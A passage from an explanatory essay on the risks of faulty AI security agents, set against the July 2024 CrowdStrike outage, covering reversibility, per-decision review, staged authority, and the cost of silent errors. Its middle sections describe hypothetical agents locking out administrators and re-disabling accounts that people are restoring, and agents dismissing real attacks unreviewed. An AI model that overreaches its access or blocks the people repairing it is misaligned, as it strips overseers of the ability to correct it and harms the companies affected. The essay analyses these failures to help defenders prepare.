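| Deleting a file | Restore it from a backup, if there is one | Loss of any changes since the backup |
| Closing the alert for a real attack | Reopen the alert in seconds | Everything the intruder did in the meantime |

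An agent that is only allowed to close alerts is not necessarily low-risk. Closing an alert is the easiest response to reverse, but if the attack was real, the delay can give the attacker time to steal data, which the company can't take back.

Reversing all of a faulty agent's actions at once would also reverse the correct ones. In July 2024 technicians could safely delete the bad version of channel file 291 from every machine because it was faulty everywhere. An agent with a slightly raised error rate still gets most of its decisions right. If two thirds of its isolations were correct and the security team lifted all of them, the team would reconnect compromised machines along with healthy ones.

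The team therefore has to review the agent's decisions one by one, starting with a record of which version made each one. At 500 alerts a day, a fault that lasted 30 days would leave one company with 15,000 doubtful verdicts. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would take 7,500 hours. The restored version could re-examine the alerts and send people only those where its verdict differs, but only if the company still has the logs, which many delete after a fixed period to save space.

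A vendor can limit the harm it might have to undo by expanding an agent's authority in stages, as well as releasing the software in stages. The new version might at first only recommend actions, then gain permission to isolate laptops, and gain permission to delete files after a long trial, if at all. Customers would get slower responses to threats during the trial, but most early mistakes would be reversible.

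### When an agent locks out the people who could repair the damage

Reversing an action is easy only if someone can still give the command. In the earlier example of 20,000 machines, the agent locked out 12 administrators. They could ask a colleague to restore their access, but that would fail if the agent had also disabled the colleague's account or isolated the server that checks passwords.

Similar problems have slowed repairs before. In 2024 some companies had stored their disk-recovery keys on servers that crashed, and in 2012 Sophos's product removed the program that would have installed the fix. Security agents are especially likely to cause such problems because attackers often use the same accounts and remote-management tools as administrators, since these are powerful. An agent that has become too sensitive to possible threats is likely to block those accounts and tools first.

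The agent might also mistake the repair for an attack. An administrator who logs in from an unfamiliar computer at 2 a.m. and re-enables a dozen powerful accounts looks much like an intruder. If the faulty agent is still running, it could disable the accounts again within seconds. The security team should suspend the agent's power to act before reversing anything, using a method that doesn't depend on the accounts or machines the agent controls.

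Companies can prepare an emergency administrator account that the agent has no permission to disable, with the password stored offline. They can also exempt the login servers and the endpoint product's management system from the agent's actions. Each exemption gives attackers a safer place to hide, so a company should keep the list short and have people watch everything on it closely. There seems to be no publicly known case of a language-model agent causing this kind of lock-out.

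### Do silent errors cost more than a crash?

Agents are safer than kernel software in some important ways. They rarely stop a whole machine, a vendor can replace a bad version centrally, and people can reverse many of the agent's actions remotely. But an error that goes unnoticed can last for weeks. CrowdStrike's faulty July file was available for 78 minutes, while Anthropic's routing fault lasted a month.

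A small rise in wrongful isolations would do far less harm than the July 2024 outage, even if it lasted a month. For the vendor with 1,000 customers and 500,000 alerts a day, a bad update that raised the rate from 1% to 1.5% across the fleet would add 2,500 wrongful isolations a day, or 75,000 in 30 days. If each took a machine out of use for an hour, the total would be 75,000 machine-hours. The 8.5 million machines that crashed in July 2024 lost 85 million machine-hours if they were out of use for an average of ten hours. A much larger rise in wrongful isolations would do more harm, but it would also produce so many complaints that the vendor would notice within a month.

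Missed attacks have no such limit, because their number can grow without anyone complaining. With the same fleet and the rates used earlier, a rise in missed attacks from 10% to 15% adds 250 a day, or 7,500 in 30 days. Most might do little harm, since an intruder usually sets off several alerts. If one in 100 led to a serious breach, the 75 breaches would have to cost $72 million each to match the $5.4 billion in losses that Parametrix estimated for the Fortune 500. If the fault lasted a year, each breach would have to cost only about $6 million, which is far more plausible for a large company.

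These rates are invented, and they apply only if attackers don't know about the weakness. Attackers who discovered that the new version reliably dismissed one technique would use it, and the agents would miss nearly all of those attacks instead of 15%. The harm could also grow as customers give agents more authority. Trout and colleagues argue that agents' capabilities are improving faster than their reliability, and that the worst incidents are becoming more severe.

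An agent that can only isolate laptops is therefore probably less dangerous than a faulty kernel driver, even if its mistakes go unnoticed for a while. An agent that closes alerts without review could eventually do more damage than the July 2024 file did, and a staged rollout would give the least protection against that error.
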